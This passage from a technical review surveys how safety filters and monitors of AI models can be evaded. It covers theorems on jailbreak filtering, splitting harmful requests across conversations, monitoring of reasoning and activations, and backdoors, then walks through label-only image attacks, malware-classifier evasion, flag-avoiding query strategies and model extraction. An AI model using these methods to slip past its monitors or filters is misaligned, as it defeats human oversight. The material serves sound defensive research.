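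Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does work for short outputs. If users can ask the model to write its reply in a code that the filter doesn't know, any innocent-looking reply might be a forbidden one in code. A filter that has to treat encoded forbidden text as forbidden must then block every reply or none. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that the filter sees only the reply. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result fails for a filter that also reads the request.

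An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several conversations. The parts of a malicious program may each have legitimate uses, so a user who knows how they fit together could ask for each part separately. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never has the whole program to check, however capable it is. Even if a filter permits only two different replies, each reply can carry one bit, so 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 replies. That many queries would be conspicuous, and Glukhov and colleagues note that the user must already know how to assemble the parts, which an amateur may not. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a limit on how much forbidden information a model's answers may leak, but finds that guaranteeing such a limit makes the model less useful.

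### From possible failures to likely ones

These theorems all show that bad cases exist. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken, because M′ is a new model built around M to open puzzles. The theorem matters most to an outside body, such as a regulator, that has to filter a model it neither trained nor trusts, while a company that filters its own honestly trained model faces a weaker adversary.

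Nor do the theorems give the cost of failures. Amer and colleagues write the expected loss per use as at least

α × σ × λ,

where α is the chance that the user is an adversary, σ the chance that this adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that would result. If α is 1 in 10,000, σ is 1% and λ is $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. If σ is one in a million instead, the bound falls to a hundredth of a cent. The impossibility theorems are compatible with either value of σ.

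Real monitors can fall well short of their theoretical limits. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine language-model monitors on detecting a leak. They averaged 60.9% in the condition where a 20-line program scored 100% and guessing would have scored 50%. Telling the monitors what to check for closed 61% of the shortfall, so most of it didn't come from a lack of ability.

### Checking the reply and the reasoning

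The most direct way around the prompt-filter theorem is to let the filter read the model's reply as well as the prompt. If the model solves the puzzle and replies in plain language, the filter doesn't need to solve it. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier reads the request and reply together, so the assumption behind Glukhov and colleagues' result on codes doesn't hold for it either. This approach works wherever the harm is recognisable in the exchange, but not when the reply remains in code or the harm appears only later. It also doesn't stop an attacker from requesting the harmless parts of a harmful task in separate conversations.

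A check can also read the model's written reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain why this reasoning should reveal long calculations. A standard language model can do only a limited number of consecutive steps before it produces the next token. To calculate for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. They put the limit at no more than 4,490 steps for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

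The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound on consecutive steps is only 2.6 times as high. A big model can therefore take more consecutive steps than a small filter mainly because it can write at length. A puzzle that requires a million squarings can't be solved in 11,662 steps, so the model would have to solve it in its written reasoning or with a tool, and both could be monitored.

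This protection depends on the reasoning staying readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines its text over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. The bound on its hidden steps is 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret the intermediate rounds, and 1.1 times if they can.

### Reading the model's own activations

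Ball and colleagues' conclusion applies to filters outside the model, whereas a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. If the model has decrypted a request to answer it, its activations may represent the request in a form that a simple classifier can recognise. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the compute for a probe at roughly a millionth of that for a separate language-model monitor. A first-stage classifier can therefore use little compute without being limited by a small model's capabilities.

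For this to work, the probe has to keep reading as the model writes its reply, because a probe that reads only the prompt will miss whatever the model works out later. It also has to find the relevant signal. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that access to the internals removes the barrier facing outside testers, and that the probe's accuracy then becomes the limit. The paper's measure of accuracy is, in effect, recall minus the false positive rate. This is close to zero for the filter in Ball and colleagues' theorem, but for a probe it has to be measured, as developers have done.

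A probe that draws on a model's knowledge can also pick up its mistakes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that models and their monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that probes meant to detect breaches of regulations responded to a general sense of risk instead of the rule in question. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that probes also need upkeep, because each depends on how one version of a model represents things.

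In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from reading the activations that produced an answer. Their monitors predicted whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's choice between two answers. Some monitors read activations from the original run, while others read the same model's activations on a reworded or reformatted transcript. The score was the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Monitors of the original run scored 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 above the best alternative. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the model process the text, even in reworded or reformatted form. This result doesn't support using small external filters, because every monitor in the comparison relied on the full-size model.

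There is also a theoretical objection to relying on a model's internals. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) that no efficient inspection can find, even with access to every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this strong form of the proof covers one specific, simple type of model, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to deliberately scrambled networks. These results matter if the trainer is malicious. They concern an inspector who doesn't have the trigger, so they leave open whether a probe would detect a backdoor when someone uses it.

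### Limiting what the model will decode or do

Developers can also undermine the assumption that the model will carry out whatever calculation reveals a hidden request. They can train it to refuse instructions it finds by decoding, limit how long it runs, or withhold tools. The prompt-filter theorem doesn't apply if the model can't do many more steps than the filter. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made arithmetic mistakes, but they expected tools for running code to remove this obstacle. Coding agents now use such tools routinely.

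Strict limits suit a narrow service, but a general assistant needs to translate, unpack files and debug code, all of which involve decoding. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model limited to pre-approved requests and replies becomes little more than a lookup table. Training the model to refuse harmful requests keeps it useful, but safety then depends on the model's own judgement, as Ball and colleagues argue it must. That judgement can fail too, since they report that a later attack inspired by their proof got harmful answers from several commercial models despite their safety training.

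An operator can sometimes control actions instead of judging text. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will delete a file, but Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can prevent every deletion without stopping any harmless program. The operator has to specify the forbidden actions in advance, and the monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it. This works for an agent that runs commands on a company's computers, but not for a chatbot whose harmful output is the text it gives to a person.

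## Laboratory experiments on finding a decision boundary

The theorems on query numbers don't cover many real classifiers, so researchers have also run experiments to measure how many queries it takes to find a boundary. Image classifiers are the easiest to study, because an attacker can set every pixel and calculate exactly how much an altered image differs from the original. An attacker has less freedom with malware, because an altered file still has to run and do what it did before.

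Most of the image experiments involve no harmful content. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a cat that a neural network labels correctly and look for an almost identical image that the network labels as something else. The correct label plays the role of a safety classifier's flag. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one.

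### The Boundary Attack

Earlier attacks on large image classifiers needed the network's internals, its scores or a surrogate. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that labels alone are enough. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that already gets a wrong label, however strange it looks, and gradually makes it more like the original:

1. Find a starting image. For an untargeted attack this is random noise, and for a targeted one it is a real picture of the target class.
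2. Make a small random change that leaves the image as far from the original as before, and query the result. If the network now gives the correct label, undo the change.
3. Take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep the step if the label is still wrong.
4. Repeat until even tiny steps towards the original restore the correct label.

A straight path to the original stops at whatever part of the boundary lies in the way, so the attack uses the sideways moves in step 2 to search for the part closest to the original. It also adjusts the length of its steps. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the bends in the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

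Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 250 larger photographs from ImageNet. Against ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet, the median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10^-7. The medians for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two attacks that use the network's internals, were 0.75 × 10^-7 and 2.2 × 10^-7. An attacker who saw only labels could therefore get about as close to the original image as one with full access to the network.

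The Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to finish, while DeepFool needed about 44 passes through the network. But an attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries produced an image that people would clearly see as a cat but that the network still labelled a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack also defeated defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped some earlier attacks by making the network's scores almost insensitive to small input changes. The attack doesn't use scores, so it still found small changes that caused misclassification, although on CIFAR-10 the median squared change more than doubled.

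Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from the company Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, and found them harder to fool. Most of the successful images had a squared change of 10^-3 to 10^-2 per pixel, which left slightly visible noise in some of them. The paper shows five examples for each model and gives no success rate.

### Estimating a direction from labels

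When a move fails, the Boundary Attack discards it and tries another. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for the failures, because they also indicate which way the boundary faces. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. A line search between the current image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary.
2. The attacker queries many copies of that point, each altered slightly in a random direction, and uses the labels to estimate which direction leads most directly away from the boundary.
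3. The attacker moves the image in that direction, halving the step if it restores the correct label. The next line search back towards the original should then meet the boundary at a closer point.

For the estimate, the attacker adds up the directions that gave a wrong label, subtracts those that gave the correct one, and divides by the number of copies. If u1 to uB are the B random directions and each s is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one, the estimate is

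(s1u1 + s2u2 + … + sBuB) / B.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and its label is wrong whenever the first pixel is brighter than a certain value. The best direction is then (1, 0), which brightens the first pixel and leaves the other unchanged. The attacker doesn't know this and tries four directions. The label is wrong for (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and correct for (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Adding the first pair, subtracting the second and dividing by four gives (0.8, −0.2), which is within 15 degrees of the best direction. A real image has many thousands of pixel values, so the estimate needs more directions. HopSkipJump tries 100 in the first round and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the round number, so it tries 200 in the fourth.

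Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with more categories) and ImageNet, with at most 25,000 queries per image. They used 100 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from each of the other datasets. The table gives the median distance between the altered image and the original. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

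| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
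| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

An ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so a distance of 9.75 means a typical change of 9.75/√150,528 ≈ 0.025 per number, or about 6 of the 255 steps between black and white. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump had reduced the typical change to 1.5 steps, while the Boundary Attack was still at 21. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, took far more queries. A filter that either flags or passes an input has only one wrong label, so the untargeted figures are the closer comparison for evasion.

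### Files that still have to work

Small changes to every pixel leave a picture recognisable, but random changes to a program usually break it. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) therefore tested every file they altered. Their files were malicious PDFs, which exploit flaws in a PDF reader to download more malware. They opened each altered document in an old version of Adobe's reader inside a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and kept the document only if it still tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original.

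The targets were two classifiers that analyze a PDF's structure without opening the file. PDFrate consists of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of them that classify the file as malicious. Hidost checks which of 6,087 structural elements a file contains. Hidost's developers designed it to resist evasion and reported that their strongest attack raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

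Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the classifier's scores. Their program made 48 copies of a malicious file and randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of each, taking the new parts from harmless PDFs. It replaced copies that no longer worked, kept those with the lowest scores and altered them again, for up to 20 generations. It then reused series of changes that had succeeded on one file as starting points for the next.

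The program found a working disguise for each of the 500 files against both classifiers. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, mostly because of the sandbox. The classifiers were easy to evade because they relied on incidental features. For example, PDFrate had learned that malicious PDFs rarely contain fonts, since their makers seldom include text. Adding ordinary pages to one file cut its score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, and the malicious part still worked.

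Files altered to evade one classifier sometimes evaded the other too. Versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two.

The result for Hidost is less impressive than it looks. Hidost missed 882 of the team's 1,384 usable malicious files before anyone tried to disguise them. The experiment used 500 files that both classifiers caught, and they all exploited one of two flaws, from 2007 and 2009.

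Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, then evaded both classifiers using only their labels, on the same 500 files. In place of the score, they counted how many random changes it took before a malicious PDF stopped working, and how many before the classifier passed it. For one file the averages were 42 and 60, so on average it broke 18 changes too early. The attacker needs a series of changes that gets the file past the classifier while it still works.

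Dang and colleagues' program uses the size of this gap as a score. It tries 20 random series of changes at a time, keeps the five with the best scores, and continues each from three-quarters of the way to the point where the file broke. It uses binary search to find where the file breaks and where the classifier first passes it, which assumes that a broken file never starts working again and that a file the classifier has passed stays passed.

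This also succeeded for all 500 files against both classifiers. Most files took at most 494 queries to PDFrate, and the hardest took 786. A simpler version that tried random series without building on the best ones needed about 1,500 queries for most files. The sandbox tests took more time. Most files needed up to 1,237 tests, at about 45 seconds each. Running that many on one virtual computer would take more than 15 hours, but the team ran 216 virtual computers at once.

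Stricter thresholds made the classifiers considerably harder to evade. With a limit of 2,500 queries per file, the label-only attack evaded PDFrate for every file at a threshold of 0.45, but for only 68% of files at 0.40 and 35% at 0.35. PDFrate's developers had reported that moving the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary files, because most scores are close to 0 or 1. This suggests that an operator could use a stricter threshold with little loss of accuracy on those files.

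With PDFrate's threshold at 0.35, Xu and colleagues' score-based attack evaded it for 26% of files, fewer than Dang and colleagues' attack, which saw only PDFrate's labels. Dang and colleagues suggest their attack did better because it also learns from how soon changes break a file. But they had turned off the part of the score-based attack that reuses successful changes from one file on the next, so the comparison doesn't show that labels are as useful as scores.

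Checking that altered malware still works remains difficult. *Tarallo* (2025) altered programs to evade detectors that monitor behaviour, and ran the original and altered versions five times each. The behaviour matched in 89% of cases, and some of the mismatches may have come from programs that don't behave the same way on every run.

### When a flagged query costs more than a passed one

All these experiments count every query equally. That makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee per query, but a social media company may suspend an account for a few forbidden pictures while allowing thousands of harmless ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed measuring the cost of an attack as

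cost = Qtotal × c0 + Qflagged × cflagged,

where Qtotal is the number of queries, Qflagged is how many of them the classifier flags, c0 is the basic cost of any query and cflagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

The experiment used several label-only attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures. A query counted as flagged if the network gave the correct label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median distance of 10, which is about the distance HopSkipJump reached with 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' test. OPT and Sign-OPT are two other attacks that estimate a direction.

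| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned to avoid flags | over 1 million | 686 |

The four original attacks rank the same on either count. The order changes only when attackers redesign them to avoid flags. OPT, which originally had the most flagged queries, then has fewer than HopSkipJump.

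The redesign changes how the attack searches for the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere along a line of 1,000 small steps between a passed image and a flagged one. Repeatedly halving the line finds it in about 10 queries, but about half of those are flagged. If the attacker starts at the passed end and moves one step at a time, the search may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. This is the same problem as finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when there is only one egg to break, which explains the paper's title. If the attacker can accept two flags, they can take strides of about 32 steps until the first flag, then go back one stride and move in single steps until the second. This takes at most about 63 queries.

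OPT gains the most from this change because it uses nearly all its queries to measure distances to the boundary. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries on altered copies close to the boundary, and about half of those are bound to be flagged.

The redesigned OPT attack makes 267 fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump, but over a million more passed ones. It is therefore better for the attacker only if a flagged query is several thousand times as harmful to them as a passed one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the redesigned attack may or may not be better.

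The trade-off between total queries and flagged queries was much better for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any single pixel. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the original and redesigned versions on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32 brightness steps out of 255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged.

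Suppose a basic query costs a tenth of a cent and a flagged one costs an extra $1, because a platform restricts an account after seven violations and a new account costs $7. The two versions then cost

- original: 225 × $0.001 + 172 × $1 = $172.23
- redesigned: 311 × $0.001 + 79 × $1 = $79.31.

The redesigned attack makes 38% more queries but would use 12 accounts instead of 25. These account figures are hypothetical because the detector in this test treated every query the same, with no penalty for flagged ones.

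*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This objection is strongest for attacks such as the redesigned OPT, which triggers 686 flags per image. It is weaker when an attacker can spread 79 flags over a dozen accounts, unless the operator can connect those accounts.

### Work since 2025

The figures for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are now mainly of historical interest because later attacks need fewer queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports a label-only attack that outperforms 13 earlier ones on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 datasets and on a newer kind of image model.

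Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, corrected a weakness in attacks designed to avoid flags, which ignore the number of passed queries. On X, formerly Twitter, an account can make 2,400 posts a day. If the platform suspends accounts after ten violations, 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. But an attack that avoids flags may also make a million passed queries, enough to fill the daily limit of about 400 accounts.

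Salmani and colleagues divide the search interval according to the cost ratio. If a flagged query costs c times as much as a passed one, the attacker tests the point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the passed end. This is ordinary halving for c = 1, and a tenth of the way along for c = 9. At c = 1,000, ordinary halving costs about 2.5 times as much as this search. They adapted the estimate of direction similarly, and report total savings of up to 40% over existing attacks in some settings.

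Most of these image experiments attack networks not trained to resist them. In *RobustBlack* (2024), two other attacks, BASES and TREMBA, succeeded 81% and 90% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50, but 3% and 5% of the time against a version built to be robust, even with four times the budget. The test allowed only very small changes to each pixel, and an attacker who just needs a recognisable picture could ignore that limit.

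For malware, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, moved from research classifiers to 11 antivirus products. With label-only access, they examined static scanning, in which the product inspects a file without running it. To build training data, they mapped which parts of each malicious file triggered detection, using an average of 66.5 queries per file. That average doesn't measure how many queries an evasion takes. Models trained on the data then guided changes to malware, which evaded the products 83.8% of the time on average. The experiment didn't test antivirus products' other defences, such as monitoring running programs and consulting online databases.

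### Bans, rate limits and changing classifiers

The experimenters could query their targets for as long as their budgets allowed. A simple rate limit would not have changed much. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, HopSkipJump's 5,000 queries take less than three minutes and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take about 11 hours. A single account on X, at 2,400 posts a day, would need 500 days for the 1.2 million queries, but less than a day for the 1,752 that HopSkipJump needed in Debenedetti and colleagues' test.

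Bans are a greater obstacle. If an operator bans an account after seven flags, HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries use up 137 accounts for one image. The redesigned RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries in three laboratory tests, or 15 to 26 accounts. None of the experiments measured how hard it is to get that many accounts, or whether an operator would notice that they belong to the same attacker. They also did not test the attacks against a system that compares queries, although successive queries in such attacks are often nearly identical.

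The experiments also assume a fixed classifier. Xu and colleagues assumed that the operator doesn't adapt to the attacker's files, and Dang and colleagues assumed that the same file always gets the same verdict. Dang and colleagues suggest that randomly reversing some verdicts when scores are close to the threshold would mislead an attacker and affect few ordinary files, but they didn't test this.

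Routine updates may offer little protection. The agreement between Yang and colleagues' models and the antivirus products fell by only 1.59% over seven months, so most of what an attacker had learned would still have been correct. Retraining a classifier during an attack, in response to it, could have a larger effect, but none of these experiments included this.

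## Laboratory experiments on copying a classifier

An attack such as HopSkipJump starts over with every new image. An attacker who has many inputs to disguise may do better to use model extraction once and then work from the copy. The surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer, so they can test any number of disguises on it without querying the original, and look inside it to see which changes matter. The operator of the original classifier sees the queries used to make the copy and, later, the finished disguises, but not the failed attempts in between, which might have led to a ban.

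### Solving for the weights

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested model extraction on services that train a model on a customer's data and then answer queries to it. These services returned precise scores along with the labels, and an attacker can use such scores to fully reconstruct a simple model.

Logistic regression, one of the most widely used classifiers, works out a weighted sum of an input's d features,

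z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd + b,

and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Anyone who sees p can reverse the second step by computing z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant b. There are d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs d + 1 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others.

Take a spam filter with two features, the number of exclamation marks and the number of links. Its weights are 1 and 2 and its constant is −3. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three messages:

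- A message with no exclamation marks and no links scores 0.0474. Since ln(0.0474/0.9526) ≈ −3, b is −3.
- A message with one exclamation mark scores 0.1192, so z is −2. The exclamation mark added 1, so w1 is 1.
- A message with one link scores 0.2689, so z is −1. The link added 2, so w2 is 2.

If the filter flags scores above 0.5, meaning z above zero, its boundary is x1 + 2x2 = 3. The attacker knows that removing one link helps as much as removing two exclamation marks, and can work out the verdict on any message without sending it. The filter passed all three queries, so a limit on flagged messages would not have stopped this attack. If the filter had returned only labels, the attacker would have learned only that these three messages pass.

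Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy logistic models trained on a range of datasets, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They then attacked models they had set up in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML.

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Personal incomes | 1,485 | 149 |
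| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per query, so its two models cost 7 and 15 cents to copy. The digit model has 64 weights and a constant for each of the ten digits, which makes 650 unknowns. The income model took more queries because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into ranges before using them, and the attackers had to find the edges of those ranges by line search.

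A decision tree sends each input down a series of branching questions to an end point, so it has no formula to solve. But the score often differed between end points, so it showed which path an input had taken. The attackers changed one feature at a time and checked whether the score changed. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank. These queries stopped partway down the tree, which let the attackers map it from the top.

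Tramèr and colleagues also copied small neural networks, though only approximately. They fitted a copy to the scores from a network with 2,225 unknown parameters. The copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

### When the service withholds its scores

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a label from K possible classes carries at most log2 K bits, so a verdict of "flagged" or "passed" carries at most one bit. Amazon gave its scores to 16 significant digits, which can carry about 53 bits. As this difference suggests, copying took many more queries when the scores were hidden. Copying linear rules with Lowd and Meek's method took about 50 times as many queries without scores as with them. Copying logistic models with several classes took about 100 times as many, or 26,000 on average, for a copy that agreed with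 the original more than 99.9% of the time.

For neural networks, an average of 108,200 label-only queries produced copies that agreed with the original on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of random ones. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attack this large would cost less than paying to use the model legitimately, but they thought it might still be worthwhile for someone trying to evade an intrusion detector.

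Rounding the scores helped much less than hiding them completely. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack against logistic models with several classes. Rounding to two places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. Real filters have also exposed scores, including a commercial email filter that researchers copied in 2019.

Lowd and Meek's method also requires an attacker who can set each feature directly. Tramèr and colleagues used a method without this requirement, in which the attacker trains a rough copy, queries the inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain, and trains it again. For linear models, this worked about as well when the service converted the inputs into features itself. That conversion was a simple recoding of categories, which is much simpler than turning a sentence into an embedding.

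### Surrogates trained from labels

An attacker who only wants to evade a classifier can make do with a much rougher copy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogates of image classifiers from labels alone, without access to the original training data:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit, and query the service for their labels.
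2. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
3. Use the surrogate to work out which small change to each image would affect its output most. Make that change, add the new images to the set and query their labels.
4. Train the surrogate again on the larger set, and repeat.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images help the surrogate learn where the original's classifications change. When Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

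To make evasive images, they used the surrogate to find out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the correct label less likely. They then shifted every pixel in that direction by 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digit.

The first target was a digit classifier that the researchers had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. The classifier misclassified 84.24% of the evasive images made with a surrogate that started from 150 standard test images. It misclassified 78.72% of those made with a second surrogate, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 queries. The second surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original.

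Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, ignoring the scores that Amazon returned. The table shows the share of 10,000 evasive images that each classifier misclassified. For the 2,000-query row, they used a refined method that adds fewer images per round.

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural-network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
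|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With 800 queries, an attacker could produce more than 9,600 images that the Amazon model misread, or about 12 per query. HopSkipJump took 1,752 queries for a single image in Debenedetti and colleagues' test, though it was attacking a much larger network and making much smaller changes. The rates in the table slightly overstate the attack's success, since both classifiers misread about 8% of unaltered digits.

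These results provide little evidence about how well Amazon or Google protected their own classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service in this experiment hosted models trained on users' data, and that Google's own image classifier was a separate, far more extensively trained product.

Evasive inputs transfer because classifiers trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that they transfer even between different types of model, such as from a neural network to a decision tree. But transfer is not guaranteed. On a traffic-sign classifier, Papernot and colleagues' success rate was between 64% and 69%. When they trained a digit classifier on images altered with the same 0.3 shift, images that fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time fooled the original only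 1.31% of the time. When they trained it on shifts half that size, 38.54% of the images fooled the original.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Copies such as the MetaMind surrogates can be judged by their accuracy or their fidelity, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong.

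Suppose a spam filter judges 95 of 100 messages correctly and lets through five spam messages. A copy that judges all 100 correctly is more accurate than the filter, but its fidelity is only 95% because it flags the five messages that the filter passes. That copy suits someone who wants a free spam filter, but an attacker can't use it to find the filter's weak spots. The attacker needs fidelity, because a copy with 100% fidelity makes the same five mistakes and can be used to find them all.

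A copy trained from queries can agree closely with the original on ordinary inputs and still be unreliable on the altered inputs that an evader cares about. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, using the same data each time but different random settings. The copies agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the original, and 60.2% of random noise images. Giving a copy the same random settings as the original raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%, because graphics processors introduce small random differences.

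This is consistent with Papernot and colleagues' success with inaccurate surrogates. Their attacker used the surrogate to find roughly which direction to change an image in, then made a large change in that direction. The surrogate could misclassify a third of all digits as long as most of those changes also moved the image across the original classifier's decision boundary. In the traffic-sign test, the least accurate surrogate, at 60% accuracy, worked as well as two with 71% accuracy. An attacker who can make only small changes can tolerate less error in the surrogate.

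Attackers can also reduce the number of queries by using unlabelled public data. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the original classifier's training pictures without their labels. With 250 queries and a method that also learns from unlabelled pictures, the copy agreed with the original on 88.8% of test pictures. A copy trained only on pictures the original had labelled needed 4,000 queries to reach 87.4%.

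Jagielski and colleagues calculated the network's weights directly, instead of training a copy, to get close to perfect fidelity. This took about 150,000 to 4.8 million queries, depending on the size of the network. Evasive images made on the recovered networks fooled the originals every time. But the method works only for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer of artificial neurons between input and output), and it needs the network's raw outputs at full 64-bit precision, so it fails if the network returns only labels.

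### Recovering a network from labels alone

Cryptographers have since found ways to recover weights from labels. Their methods apply to networks of ReLU neurons, a common type whose output is zero until its input passes a threshold and then increases linearly. The decision boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by line search and follows the boundary until it bends. After finding enough bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can calculate the ratios between its weights, and then uses a further test to determine on which side of the bend the neuron is active. Once the attacker has the first layer, they use it to work out the second, and so on.

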